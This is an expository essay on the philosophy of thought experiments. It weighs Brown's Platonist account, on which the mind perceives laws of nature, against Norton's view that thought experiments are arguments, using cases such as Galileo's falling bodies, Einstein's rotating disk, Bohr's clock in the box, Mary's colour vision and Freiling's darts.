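The law is supposed to imply the regularity, since if being F requires being G, every F must be G. The regularity does not imply the law, because things can match a pattern without anything requiring them to. If F is being a book in Bob's office and G is being in English, the regularity holds, but N(F, G) does not. A French novel would stay French if somebody carried it in. A real law lets us say what would have happened in cases that never arose, and Armstrong, Dretske and Tooley hope to explain why.

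N is an odd kind of necessity because it could have been absent. In our world being F requires being G, but in some other possible world it might require something else, G′. Brown follows Tooley, who holds that universals exist outside space and time and that a law can exist even if nothing ever falls under it. Armstrong and Dretske reject this Platonism.

Brown can now put the argument together:

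1. We can perceive some abstract objects, namely mathematical ones.
2. Laws of nature are abstract objects too.
3. So we may be able to perceive laws of nature.

The argument would be invalid without the word "may", as Grundmann shows with a parallel. We can see some light waves, and ultraviolet light consists of light waves, but we cannot see ultraviolet light. Brown himself is cautious, and in his book he only asks whether it would not be surprising if we could perceive sets but not laws.

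Grundmann doubts that we can safely infer that we know laws of nature in the same way we know mathematical facts. Mathematical facts could not have been different, whereas laws, on Brown's account, could have been. Mathematics also describes something unchanging, while a law concerns what will happen when some condition is met.

Stuart finds that Brown can also be read as offering the best explanation of why thought experiments succeed in science. This reading seems more promising. The first argument then gives us a success to explain, and the second shows that perceiving laws is at least a candidate explanation. But whether it is the best one depends on the alternatives. Brown recognises this, agreeing with Norton that the argument view should be the default and accepting that the burden of proof is on himself.

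### Laws that could have been otherwise

Grundmann asks how anyone can know without checking that gold does not fall faster than copper, if it could have done so. This seems to be the most serious objection. In a world where gold did fall slightly faster, a Salviati could make the same speech and his friends could find equal fall just as obvious, but they would be wrong. We cannot tell from the thought experiment alone that we are not in their position.

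People can have a priori knowledge of some facts that could have been otherwise. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that if people define a metre as the length of a certain stick, they can know without measuring that the stick is one metre long, although it could have been longer or shorter. But they know this because of how they defined "metre". Grundmann notes that Brown cannot use this explanation, since Brown says that we know laws by perceiving them rather than by understanding words. People can also assert a law of physics in a world where it is false.

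Brown could say that we perceive a law while the people in the other world suffer an illusion, as one traveller sees a lake and another sees a mirage. But light from the real lake causes the first traveller's experience. An abstract law does not seem able to cause anything, so some philosophers have concluded that nobody could know about one.

That conclusion is too quick, because we know some facts about the future, and future events do not cause our present beliefs. Grundmann also sets out a good reply for the mathematical Platonist. We normally want a causal link between facts and beliefs because without one, the facts could easily have been different while our beliefs stayed the same. But 7 could not have failed to be prime. So if our way of forming mathematical beliefs is stable and leads to the truth, there is no danger that our beliefs will fail to match the facts. This reply works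 only for facts that could not have been otherwise, however, and on Brown's account the laws of nature could have been.

A Platonist could give up the troublesome assumption and say that laws are necessary without qualification. Some philosophers hold that properties could not have obeyed different laws, but they are usually empiricists, and Grundmann knows of no Platonist who holds this view. Brown's coloured objects would still show that Galileo's law is not a truth of logic, since a fact can be necessary without being a truth of logic. But we can easily conceive of light travelling at twice its actual speed, and the Platonist would have to say that this is impossible. She could then no longer treat what we can conceive as a reliable guide to what is possible.

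Bas van Fraassen raised a different difficulty, about the step from N(F, G) to the regularity. If a law is a relation between two universals outside space and time, it is unclear why stones in Pisa should conform to it, and calling the relation "necessitation" does not explain why. Philosophers have proposed many answers, but none is generally accepted. This is awkward for Brown, because a person who perceived only the relation between universals would still need some way to learn from it how stones fall. Stuart asks whether we deduce this step, perceive it or learn it by observation.

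He adds that since 1991 the universals account of laws has lost support to alternatives, such as the view that things behave as they do because of their essences. Brown could adapt, because if things have essences or abstract structures that fix their behaviour, a Platonist can claim to perceive those instead. So his account does not depend on N(F, G), though he would have to rebuild the second argument.

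Another problem is that physicists have learned so few laws this way. If mathematical Platonism is right, mathematicians know all their axioms by intuition. Physicists get nearly all their laws from real experiments, and Grundmann complains that Brown does not explain the difference. A defender might say that the mind's eye responds to only a few laws, just as our eyes respond to only a narrow band of light. This reply is coherent, but it weakens the second argument. If the mind's eye cannot see most laws, we have less reason to expect it to see any given one.

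Philosophy, by contrast, is full of thought experiments that seem to refute one theory and establish another. Stuart points out that, by Brown's reasoning, there should then be laws of ethics and of personal identity for people to perceive. Brown may be happy to accept such laws, but anyone already hesitant about his account will find it less attractive.

### How strange is the mind's eye?

Many people reject Brown's account because they find it incredible that a mind could perceive something outside space and time. Brown replies that ordinary sight is mysterious too. Scientists can follow light into the eye and signals into the brain, but they cannot explain how brain activity becomes a conscious experience or a belief. Rowbottom, who rejects much of Brown's philosophy, agrees with him here. He observes that there are gaps between the light-sensitive cells in our eyes but none in what we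 see, and thinks nobody really understands why.

Sight involves one mystery, which is how the brain gives rise to the mind. Grundmann points out that intuition involves the same mystery and a second one, which is how anything abstract could affect a brain.

Brown's better reply is that people can know things without understanding how they know them. The ancients had badly mistaken theories of vision and still knew by looking whether it was raining. You can know that you have a headache without any theory of introspection. This seems right, so the mystery of how people perceive laws does not by itself refute Brown. But people could be confident that they see things without a theory of vision, whereas Brown and Norton disagree about whether people perceive laws at all.

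Rowbottom raises a narrower version of the worry. He grants Brown that universals exist, that we perceive mathematical objects, and that laws are connections between universals. He holds that we come to know the universals in laws through our senses, as we come to know roundness by seeing round things. That may explain how we know each property, but it does not explain how we perceive that one property necessitates another. According to Rowbottom, our best accounts of ordinary perception leave no comparable gap.

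Brown insists that intuition can go wrong, and his own examples include failures. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge. If it bounces back, it must have hit something beyond the supposed edge, which is itself in space. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. The argument persuaded people for centuries, but we now know that space could be finite and have no edge, as a circle has a finite length and no end. In mathematics, it seemed obvious that any description picks out a set until Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which contains itself if and only if it does not. Gödel thought such paradoxes were hardly more of a problem for mathematics than optical illusions are for physics.

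Fallibility makes Brown's view more believable, but it raises the question of which should have priority when an intuition and an experiment disagree. Stuart asks this and finds no answer in Brown's book. Physicists would surely trust the experiment. If careful measurements had shown gold outpacing copper in a vacuum, no one would have kept Galileo's law because it looked obvious. Trusting the experiment is compatible with a priori knowledge, since an observation can overturn a belief that did not come from observation. But it suggests that much of our present confidence in the law comes from the measurements.

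### The setting as an instrument

Brown's comparison with real experiments implies a limit on what a thought experimenter may stipulate, though he does not offer a theory of stipulation. An experimenter chooses her apparatus and then has to accept whatever reading she gets. Similarly, a thought experimenter may choose the balls, the string and the height of the tower, and these choices put her in a position to see something. If she also chooses the result, she is like someone who paints the needle of a gauge at 20 degrees and so cannot learn the temperature even by reading the dial correctly.

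Galileo's thought experiment does well by this standard. Salviati does not stipulate how fast the joined stones fall, so if we see that the stones fall at equal speed, we discover it. If he had asked Simplicio to imagine two stones that always fall together, he would have stipulated the result.

Leaving out a disturbance is different from choosing the result, and it may help us notice a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing work by Brown from 2013, uses the phrase "Platonic idealisation" for something narrower than the thesis that a more perfect case gives a clearer view of a law. According to special relativity, an object moving at close to the speed of light is shorter along its direction of motion, but a person watching it fly past would see it as rotated because of the way its light reaches the eye. Physicists who picture the object as shortened are ignoring what anyone would see, even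 with every physical disturbance gone, to focus on the shortening. They can do so safely because they already know from relativity that the rotation is only an optical effect.

Newton's spheres are a harder case. The taut cord is supposed to be the phenomenon, but in Brown's version it is already part of the description. When Berkeley and Mach denied that the cord would be taut, they were rejecting a stipulation. We could try to repair the thought experiment by stipulating only that the spheres rotate and then seeing whether the cord tightens. But in an otherwise empty universe, the pair could rotate only with respect to space, whose existence Newton wanted to establish. He could still appeal to weights that people have whirled on real strings, and assume that taking away the rest of the universe would make no difference. That would be a reasonable argument, but its support would come from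 the real strings and that assumption.

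## Norton's account: a thought experiment is an argument

If Newton's spheres depend on what people know about real strings, we can learn about space from them only by building on what we already know. Norton thinks the same is true of every successful thought experiment in science. He presumes that pure thought cannot produce new knowledge, except perhaps of logical truths, and can only transform the knowledge we have. For the result to be knowledge, the transformation must preserve truth, or at least be likely to. Deductive arguments preserve truth, good inductive arguments probably do, and Norton knows of no other kind of transformation that does either. He concludes that thought experiments are arguments, though their vivid details disguise this.

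A reader who believes in the mind's eye will reject the presumption, and Norton does not try to prove it. But he also supports his view by rewriting thought experiments from many parts of physics as arguments, including some that other philosophers thought could not be rewritten this way. A single case that nobody could rewrite would refute him, and he does not expect anyone to find one.

### Two theses

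Norton makes two claims, and a person could accept the first without the second.

- **Justification.** We can reconstruct any thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and we are justified in believing its outcome only as far as that argument justifies it.
- **Performance.** To carry out a thought experiment is to carry out an argument, even if the thinker abbreviates it and leaves out premises.

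Someone who accepted only the claim about justification might say that Einstein's imagination worked by some process other than argument, and that the rest of us use arguments to check his results. Norton concedes that the claim about performance is partly a matter for psychologists, and that a prudent philosopher might wait for their verdict. Even without the claim about performance, the claim about justification would tightly limit what thought experiments can teach.

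Norton defends the claim about performance anyway. We read thought experiments on a page and follow them step by step, as we do other persuasive writing. He also notes that Salviati promises Simplicio a short and conclusive "dimonstrazione", which one English translation renders as "argument". His main reason, though, is that thought experiments seem able to establish exactly what arguments can. This suggests that they work by argument, just as we would suspect a clairvoyant of reading our high school yearbook if she never told us anything that wasn't in it.

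Norton uses "argument" broadly. Critics have described him as requiring arguments to be deductive, symbolic, or derived within a definite theory, and he replies that he requires none of these. Sören Häggqvist makes the opposite criticism, that Norton is too lenient in admitting inductive inference.

One of Ernst Mach's examples shows how informal such an argument can be. Mach imagines dropping a stone from higher and higher above the Earth. Even at the height of the moon, we would expect it to fall, though less strongly. The moon is made of many stones, so it must be falling toward the Earth too. This reasoning generalises from familiar heights to an unfamiliar one, so its conclusion can't be deduced from what happens to stones near the ground. Norton readily calls it an argument with premises from experience.

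### Einstein's disk, line by line

Norton's model case is Einstein's rotating disk thought experiment from 1912. Norton reconstructs the reasoning in six steps, the first four of which are premises. The last column of the table adds the source of support for each step.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | In Euclidean geometry, a disk's circumference is π times its diameter. | Mathematics |
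| D2 | The geometry of a disk that is not rotating is Euclidean. | Established theory |
| D3 | A rod along a radius of the rotating disk moves at right angles to its own length, so its length does not change. | Special relativity, applied to the stipulated rotation |
| D4 | A rod along the rim moves in the direction of its own length, so it contracts. | Special relativity, applied to the stipulated rotation |
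| D5 | So the measured circumference of the rotating disk is more than π times its measured diameter. | Inference from D2, D3 and D4 |
| D6 | So the geometry of the rotating disk is not Euclidean. | Inference from D1 and D5 |

With special relativity we can also calculate the size of the effect. If the rim moves at speed v and light moves at speed c, each rod on the rim shrinks to √(1 − v²/c²) of its resting length. More rods then fit around the rim, so that

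measured circumference / measured diameter = π / √(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.6 of the speed of light, the rods shrink to 0.8 of their length, and the ratio is about 3.93 instead of 3.14.

Since the particulars of a thought experiment do not affect its general conclusion, Norton infers what he calls the *elimination thesis*. It states that whatever a successful scientific thought experiment establishes, we could also establish by an argument that is not a thought experiment. In the disk example, we would only have to replace the disk with "any uniformly rotating frame of reference". Norton admits that the resulting argument may be harder to follow, so a physics teacher has good reason to keep the disk.

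### Known truths as premises

Norton holds that knowledge of the world enters a thought experiment through its premises, so an argument about an invented scenario can teach us more than what would follow if the scenario were real. Sometimes the thinker asserts a premise on the authority of a theory, as Einstein did with the contraction of rods. Other premises are so familiar that nobody mentions them. For example, when we imagine travelling to the edge of the universe, we rely on our experience that whenever we could not pass a boundary in space, something beyond it stood in our way.

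Mach's argument about the stone ends with a conclusion about the real moon. That conclusion doesn't need the condition "if there were a stone at that height", because the imagined stone was only a way of extending what we know about stones to the moon.

The conclusion about the disk applies to anything that rotates uniformly, and many real things, such as roundabouts and the Earth, very nearly do. It therefore has consequences for the Earth as well as for an imaginary disk. If we ignore gravity, the formula implies that the equator, measured with rods that turn with the Earth, is about a twentieth of a millimetre longer than Euclid's geometry would allow.

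Whether a result is conditional therefore depends on the particular argument. If the thinker knows that all the premises are true, she can assert the conclusion outright. If a premise is only a stipulation, the conclusion normally depends on it, unless she can discharge it as in a proof by contradiction.

### Why reliable thought experiments need a logic

Norton also argues for his view without assuming empiricism. Thought experiments can go wrong, but we think we can use them reliably, meaning that we sometimes have good reason to believe their results. Norton asks what that reason could be.

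If thought experiments had a good track record, we could trust them without knowing how they worked, just as we could trust an oracle that had been right for many years. But their record is poor. Supporters of nearly every scientific theory, "from the profound to the profoundly false", have had little trouble finding thought experiments in its favour.

Norton says that an author's reputation, even Einstein's, is also not enough to show that a thought experiment succeeds. We carry out a thought experiment by reading a text, so we should be able to tell from the text whether it succeeds. The mark of success must therefore be something readers can recognise in the thought experiment itself. It must also be common to good thought experiments, because if this one just happened to work, readers would need someone else to vouch for it.

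The mark of a good thought experiment also cannot include its irrelevant details. A good thought experiment must have a form that it shares with other good ones, and content that we can vary freely. Logicians draw the same distinction. "All Fs are Gs, and this is an F, so it is a G" is a good form of argument whatever we put in place of F and G. Norton calls any system of such forms a *logic* in the most general sense, provided that some identifiable feature separates the inferences it allows from those it does not. His conclusion, the *reliability thesis*, is that if people can use thought experiments reliably, the thought experiments must be arguments in this broad sense, or we must be able to reconstruct them as arguments.

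Such a logic might be exotic, and some psychologists would say it consists of rules for manipulating mental models, but Norton expects the familiar logics to be enough. Scientists have used thought experiments for centuries, and Mach wrote prominently about them more than a hundred years ago. If thought experiments relied on a special form of inference, some logician would probably have described it by now. Norton grants that this argument is not decisive, since the logicians may have been "lazy or blind".

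Norton warns that the reliability thesis is weaker than it looks. His notion of a logic is so general that almost any systematic procedure would count. If people perceived laws of nature with the mind's eye according to rules that others could learn, those rules would be a logic too. Brown could therefore accept the thesis, though he would have to find the rules that govern this kind of perception.

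A good logical form can guarantee that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments*, goes further and argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never gives a thought experiment any deep justification. He thinks empiricists should evaluate thought experiments more the way they evaluate laboratory experiments.

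Norton's work on induction makes this objection harder to dismiss, because he argues that induction has no universal rules. From the melting point of one sample of pure copper, we can safely infer the melting point of all pure copper. The same inference about wax would be bad, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so we need to know some chemistry to tell which is good. Norton allows that the forms themselves can contain facts about the world. For example, "if something is human, then it is mortal" lets us infer that Socrates is mortal. That may answer Stuart, but it means a reader cannot always tell from the text alone whether a thought experiment succeeds.

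### When thought experiments contradict each other

Norton proposes a test for any theory of how thought experiments work. Sometimes one thought experiment supports a result and another, which he calls an *anti thought experiment*, supports its negation. At least one of them must have failed, and a good theory should let us explain what went wrong within it, not just know from some other source that it failed.

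Physicists expect the same of real experiments. In 1921 D. C. Miller repeated a famous experiment that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that people once thought carried light. He reported detecting this motion. Einstein suggested that tiny temperature differences in the equipment could have produced the result, rather than simply replying that relativity ruled it out.

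Norton's oldest pair concerns the size of the universe. Aristotle argued that the universe cannot be infinite, because he believed that it rotates and that an infinite universe could not. In the thought experiment, an infinitely long pointer turns about a centre, some distance from an infinite straight line. The pointer starts parallel to the line and crosses it once it has turned slightly. But there is no first angle at which it crosses. The first angle cannot be 20 degrees, because the pointer was already crossing at 10, and it cannot be 10, because the pointer was already crossing at 5. Aristotle concluded that the pointer never crosses the line, which is absurd.

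Archytas, a follower of Pythagoras, argued that the universe cannot be finite. He imagined standing at its edge and trying to stretch out his hand or stick. It would be absurd if he could not, but if he could, there would be something beyond the edge, either a body or a place for one.

Norton leaves readers to find the mistakes in both arguments. Aristotle wrongly assumed that if the pointer starts to cross the line, there must be a first angle at which it does so. There need be no first angle, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. If the line is one kilometre from the centre, the pointer crosses it about 57 kilometres away after turning one degree, and about 5,700 kilometres away after turning a hundredth of a degree. The crossing point was further away at every earlier moment of the turn, so there was no first moment of crossing. Archytas wrongly assumed that a finite universe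 must have an edge, as Lucretius did with his spear. Both arguments fail, so neither shows how big the universe is, and finding the mistake in one thought experiment does not show that its rival is correct.

Einstein's disk also has a rival. In a letter to Einstein of July 1919, Joseph Petzold suggested thinking of the disk as a set of concentric rings. Each ring moves along its own circumference as it rotates, so its circumference should contract while its diameter stays the same. The circumference would then be less than π times the diameter, whereas Einstein had concluded that it is more.

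Norton replies that nobody could set a rigid ring rotating without destroying its rigidity, because the contraction would shatter the ring. At 0.6 of the speed of light, for example, the ring's material would shorten to 0.8 of its original length if nothing held it. But Euclid's geometry still holds for somebody standing beside the ring, so if the ring keeps its diameter, its circumference must still be π times that diameter. The material is then a fifth too short, and because it is rigid and cannot stretch, it must break.

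Einstein's disk is also rigid, but none of steps D1 to D6 requires it to have kept its shape while it sped up. Einstein needs only a disk that is already turning steadily, with loose rods lying on it. The rods on the rim are free to contract, so more of them fit. Rigidity therefore does not defeat Einstein's argument as it does Petzold's, and we learn this by examining the role that rigidity plays in each.

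Paul Ehrenfest investigated a third version in 1910, as did Vladimir Varičak in 1911. At some instant, an observer copies marks from the spinning disk onto a sheet of tracing paper that is not spinning. Varičak argued that the copied figures would be Euclidean because the paper obeys Euclid's geometry. He was right about the paper, but Einstein had asked what rods on the disk would measure. The argument gives the same answer for the disk only if we assume that copying the marks preserves the distances those rods would measure, which is false according to special relativity.

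### Can the mind's eye settle such disputes?

Norton argues against Brown with a thought experiment that seems to refute special relativity. Someone cuts a long rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that the rod exactly fits. The rod then drifts through space towards the slot at an angle, always parallel to it. Seen from the plate, the moving rod has contracted, so it slips through easily. Seen from the rod, the moving slot has contracted, so the rod cannot get through. Both cannot be true, so it seems to follow that moving bodies do not contract.

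Written as an argument, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Seen from the plate, the rod contracts and passes through the slot.
2. Seen from the rod, the process is the same, except that the rod and the slot have changed places.
3. If so, the rod passes through on the first description and does not pass through on the second.

Norton finds the mistake in the second line. Special relativity implies that if the rod and the slot are parallel as seen from the plate, they are not parallel as seen from the rod. The tilt between them lets a longer rod pass through a shorter slot. The rod gets through on both descriptions, and moving bodies do contract.

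This thought experiment appears to destroy one theory and establish another, which is Brown's criterion for cases in which we perceive a law of nature. But the law it appears to establish is false. Brown can say that the mind's eye, like ordinary sight, sometimes errs. Norton objects that he sees no way to tell when it does. If the result contradicts special relativity, we might have refuted special relativity rather than made an error. Brown could point to the false assumption about symmetry, but he would then be evaluating the thought experiment as an argument, as Norton recommends.

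Ordinary sight is different, according to Norton, because even people with no theory of vision know a lot about when it fails. We see nothing with our eyes covered, judge depth badly with one eye shut, and see poorly in dim light. People could also eventually find out why Galileo was wrong about Saturn. Norton recalls that Galileo blamed other observers' telescopes or eyes for making Saturn look oblong, and was then sure from his own "excellent instrument" that the planet had two separate stars beside it. Better telescopes later showed that these were its rings.

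In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brown and his co-author reply that there may be similar rules for intuition. Someone drunk or inattentive will probably not intuit anything of philosophical value, and psychologists could no doubt discover more rules. This is a fair start, but it does not help with contradictory pairs. A sober and attentive reader can find both Aristotle and Archytas convincing, and knowing that she is sober will not help her find where either went wrong.

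Norton's method has a limit too. Rewriting the case of the rod as an argument shows that it depends on an assumption about symmetry, but to show that the assumption is false we need special relativity, the theory that the thought experiment was supposed to test. A physicist who doubted relativity could accept Norton's reconstruction and still reject length contraction rather than the symmetry assumption. Unlike Brown's account, the reconstruction would at least show her exactly which two claims she had to choose between, so she could look for evidence about them.

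### Counting molecules

Brown agrees that if every thought experiment is an argument and all knowledge comes from experience, then thought experiments cannot take us beyond experience. So he has to reject at least one of these claims, and he focuses on the first. He grants that Norton might be able to reconstruct every thought experiment as an argument, but does not think this would show that thought experiments *are* arguments.

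Suppose someone claimed that we judge which of two people is bigger by counting their molecules, and showed by laborious calculation that the person we called bigger always had more. We would still be right to believe that we judge size by looking at people's shapes. Brown concludes that Norton must also show that the argument is present in the thought experiment, at least in rudimentary form, where a thinker could readily grasp it.

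Norton more or less accepts this condition, since he expects the forms of argument to be simple enough for people to use tacitly. Einstein's disk meets it easily, because the six steps are little more than a tidier version of the original story. Galileo's falling bodies are a harder case, because Norton's reconstruction needs the premise that speed depends only on weight. It is not obvious that readers who leap to "everything falls alike" have used this premise without noticing, since they may simply have failed to consider anything else.

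Brown's comparison mainly threatens Norton's claim about performance. It could also threaten his claim about justification, since we are justified in thinking that one person is bigger by what we see, not by the number of molecules. If we could see laws of nature in a similar way, we might be justified in believing them even without a good argument. The comparison gives us no reason to think that we do see them, but it does show that we can't conclude there is nothing more to a thought experiment just because there is an argument.

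Norton would reply that it would be a strange coincidence if another source of knowledge never took us further than arguments do. In the case of the molecules, we can explain the coincidence, because bigger people contain more molecules. Brown can try a similar explanation, that accurate perception and sound arguments should agree because both lead to the truth. This explains why they agree when a thought experiment succeeds, but not why, when one fails, we can also find a false premise or a bad inference, as we can with the rod and the slot. If the mind's eye were a separate faculty, it should sometimes fail even when the argument is sound.

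The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related objection that we can also rewrite any real experiment as an argument, yet nobody thinks this makes real experiments dispensable. That is true, but the rewritten argument has to include a premise, such as "the litmus paper turned red", that somebody had to learn by looking. Einstein's argument about the disk has no such premise, since he could have known all four of its premises before he imagined anything. Brown would need a thought experiment in which imagining the scenario supplies a premise that we could not have got in any other way.

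### Mary and the blue banana

Brown thinks the phenomenon in a thought experiment, such as the taut cord between Newton's spheres, comes from imagining the scenario. He thinks counter thought experiments, which deny the phenomenon, support this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the phenomenon the "non-propositional heart" of a scenario, meaning that it is not a statement and so not a premise or a conclusion.

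Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything physics and neuroscience could teach her about colour, but who has only ever seen black, white and grey. One day she sees a red tomato. Surely she learns something new: what it is like to see red. If so, she did not know everything about colour before, although she knew every physical fact about it. This counts against *physicalism*, the view that everything is physical.

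Daniel Dennett retells the story with a bright blue banana. Mary looks at it and says that someone is trying to trick her, because bananas are yellow. She can tell that this one is blue because she knows everything physical about how people perceive colours, including how each colour would affect her. In this version she learns nothing new, so the story doesn't refute physicalism. Dennett finds his version as plausible as Jackson's, and complains about the "Mariology" of philosophers who continue to rely on the original.

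It is easy, however, to state what Dennett denies. Put briefly, Jackson's argument is:

1. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. (Stipulation)
2. Someone like that would learn something new on first seeing red.
3. So there is something to know about colour besides the physical facts.

Dennett accepts the stipulation and rejects the second line, which he thinks we find obvious only because we forget how much Mary knows. His counter thought experiment therefore attacks a premise. Mach's reply to Newton's bucket can also be read as attacking a premise, and Norton lists the bucket and the reply as one of his contradictory pairs. People who deny a phenomenon are usually denying a conditional claim, that *if* things were as described, the phenomenon would occur.

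Brown could answer that people come to believe the second line by picturing Mary in front of the tomato, not by inferring it from anything. That may well be true, but Norton can still ask what makes the belief reasonable. The most likely answer is that we remember seeing or tasting something for the first time and finding that nobody's description had prepared us for it. These memories are evidence about people who know a little science. They are much weaker evidence about Mary, who is stipulated to know all of it, because none of us has ever met such a person. Picturing the scene again more vividly does not strengthen the evidence.

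### One clock, two arguments

Bishop (1999), in *Why Thought Experiments Are Not Arguments*, draws an objection to Norton from the history of a single thought experiment. Einstein devised it against quantum mechanics, and Niels Bohr used it to defend the theory. According to quantum mechanics, nobody can fix both the energy of a process and its timing with unlimited precision. The uncertainties ΔE and Δt must satisfy, roughly,

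ΔE × Δt ≥ h,

where h is Planck's constant. Einstein imagined a box full of light, with a clock inside that opens a shutter for an instant and lets out a single particle of light. The clock fixes the time. Weighing the box before and after gives the lost mass, and E = mc² turns this into the lost energy. It seems that we could make both measurements as precise as we liked.

Bohr replied that weighing the box disturbs the clock. Suppose the box hangs from a spring and we read its height to within Δq. Quantum mechanics then makes its momentum uncertain by at least about h/Δq. To detect a change of mass Δm in a weighing that lasts for a time T, this uncertainty must be smaller than the momentum that gravity gives to Δm in that time:

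h/Δq < T × g × Δm.

But general relativity implies that a clock's rate depends on its height in a gravitational field. If the height is uncertain by Δq, the clock's reading becomes uncertain by

Δt = T × g × Δq / c².

Together these give Δt > h/(Δm × c²). Since Δm × c² is the uncertainty in the energy, ΔE × Δt is greater than h, as quantum mechanics requires.

Bishop argues that Einstein and Bohr disagreed about the outcome of one thought experiment and reconstructed it with two different arguments. One thing cannot be identical to two different things, so the thought experiment cannot be the arguments. He expects this to hold whenever scientists disagree about how a thought experiment turns out.

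Norton replies that there were two thought experiments, each with its own argument. Einstein's thought experiment took place in a classical spacetime, where a clock's height doesn't affect its rate, and Bohr's took place in a relativistic one. The thought experiments were similar, and so were the arguments. If we ignore the difference in spacetime and count one thought experiment, we can also ignore the premises about spacetime and count one argument, so the number of arguments equals the number of thought experiments either way.

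The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns Bishop's objection into a dilemma. If there were two thought experiments, Einstein and Bohr were talking past each other. If there was only one, and many arguments can correspond to it, it is unclear what it means to call thought experiments arguments.

Norton can accept that Einstein and Bohr had two different thought experiments and still deny that they talked past each other, because they were disagreeing about a premise. Their arguments shared the box, the shutter, the clock and the weighing, but reached opposite answers to the same question. Bohr identified a premise that Einstein needed, that weighing the box does not affect the clock, and gave a reason to reject it.

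Bishop is still right that we usually speak of "the" clock in the box as one thought experiment, just as we speak of one Mary thought experiment whether she is looking at a tomato or a banana. We tend to count thought experiments by their scenarios and arguments by their premises, so it is awkward to say that they are the same things. But this awkwardness affects only the claim that performing a thought experiment is performing an argument. To choose between Einstein and Bohr, physicists had to decide whether gravity affects clocks, and agreeing on how many thought experiments there were would not have settled that.

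## Whether imagination adds anything that argument lacks

Brown looks for counterexamples to Norton's account in mathematics, where he can set aside Norton's requirement that premises come from experience and test only the claim that thought experiments are arguments.

He begins with a picture of a staircase made of unit squares, with one square in the first column, two in the second, and so on up to n in the last. The staircase has 1 + 2 + ... + n squares. A straight line from its bottom corner to its top corner cuts the top square of every column in half. Below the line is a triangle with an area of n²/2, because it is half of an n by n square. Above the line are n half-squares with a total area of n/2. So

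1 + 2 + ... + n = n²/2 + n/2.

With four columns, the triangle has an area of 8 and the half-squares add 2, which makes 10.

Mathematicians usually prove this formula by *induction*. They show that it holds for 1, and that if it holds for some number n, it also holds for n + 1, because adding n + 1 to n²/2 + n/2 gives (n + 1)²/2 + (n + 1)/2. Brown doubts that the picture contains this proof, even in a rough form. When he asks audiences of mathematicians, about half say they see induction in it and the rest insist they do not. He admits that the example is unlikely to settle the matter.

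Norton does not need induction, though, because the reasoning about areas is already an argument, which anyone can follow while looking at the picture. He also regards Euclid's proofs as arguments about figures. Any drawing of the staircase has a particular number of columns, so the viewer still has to realise that the number makes no difference. One way is to notice that each new column adds one half-square above the line and enlarges the triangle to match. This is close to induction, which may be why half of the mathematicians think they see induction in the picture.

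### Two darts and the size of a line

Brown's other example concerns the *continuum hypothesis*, which mathematicians cannot prove or refute in the ordinary way. A set is *countable* if it is finite or if we can list its members as first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but Georg Cantor proved that the points on a line are not, because any list of them leaves some out. The continuum hypothesis is the conjecture that every set of points on a line is either countable or as large as the whole line.

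The hypothesis came first on David Hilbert's famous list of open problems in 1900. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that if the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are consistent, nobody can refute the hypothesis or prove it from them. In 1986 the mathematician Chris Freiling offered a refutation anyway. Freiling (1986), in *Axioms of Symmetry*, called it a simple philosophical "proof", and based it on imagining darts thrown at a line. In Brown's version, it goes like this:

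1. A *well ordering* arranges a set so that every non-empty part of it has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers is a well ordering. The left-to-right order of points on a line is not, because there is no first point to the right of 0. ZFC implies that some other arrangement of the points is a well ordering, although nobody has ever found one.
2. If the continuum hypothesis is true, we can choose this arrangement so that only countably many points come before any given point. Whole numbers behave similarly on a smaller scale, since each has finitely many numbers before it and infinitely many after it.
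3. Throw two perfectly sharp darts at random, and independently, at the line between 0 and 1. They land on points p and q, and one of these comes earlier in the well ordering. Suppose it is p. Then p belongs to the countable set of points that come before q.
4. Because the throws are independent, we may treat the dart that hit q as the first one thrown. It fixes a countable set, and the other dart then lands in that set.
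5. The probability of hitting a countable set fixed in advance is zero. If q is the earlier point, the same reasoning applies with the darts swapped.

The fifth step relies on the standard fact that a dart has zero chance of hitting a countable set. We can cover the first point of the set with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. The intervals have a total length of at most ε, which we can make as small as we like, so the dart's chance of hitting the set is smaller than any positive number.

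If the continuum hypothesis is true, something with zero probability happens every time anyone throws two darts. Brown finds this absurd and concludes that the hypothesis is false. Improbable things happen all the time. A passing car's licence number may have had only a one in a million chance of appearing, but nobody picked it out beforehand, whereas Brown thinks one dart picks out a set before we consider where the other lands.

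Freiling stated the intuition behind the argument as an *axiom of symmetry*. Suppose a rule f assigns a countable set of points f(x) to every point x. According to the axiom, there are always two points, x and y, neither of which belongs to the set assigned to the other. If we let f(x) contain x and everything before it in the well ordering, no such pair exists, so the axiom contradicts the continuum hypothesis.

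Hamkins (2012), in *Is the Dream Solution of the Continuum Hypothesis Attainable?*, also proves the converse. If the continuum hypothesis is false, we can choose a set of points that has the smallest uncountable size and is still smaller than the whole line. The countable sets that f assigns to these points are together no larger than the chosen set, so some point y lies outside all of them. Since f(y) is countable, it leaves out at least one of the chosen points, x. Neither x nor y is then in the set that f assigns to the other, as the axiom of symmetry requires. Within ZFC, the axiom is therefore equivalent to the denial of the continuum hypothesis.

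### What "independent" has to mean

Brown conjectures that the crucial intuition is perceiving that the darts are random and independent, though he is not at all confident of this. But the thought experimenter stipulates both properties. Real darts have blunt tips, so we cannot learn how a dart that hits a single point would behave by throwing them.

In textbook probability theory, two dart throws are independent if the chance that they land in two given regions is the product of the separate chances. This definition applies only to regions with a definite length. Throws that are independent in this sense cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, because mathematicians build the textbook theory inside ZFC, and nobody can refute the hypothesis from ZFC. Brown accepts this and says he has a different concept of randomness in mind.

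We can see a limit of the textbook theory by asking how likely p is to come before q in the well ordering. The probability seems to be 0 if we hold q fixed, because p must then land in a countable set, but 1 if we hold p fixed, because q can then land anywhere outside a countable set.

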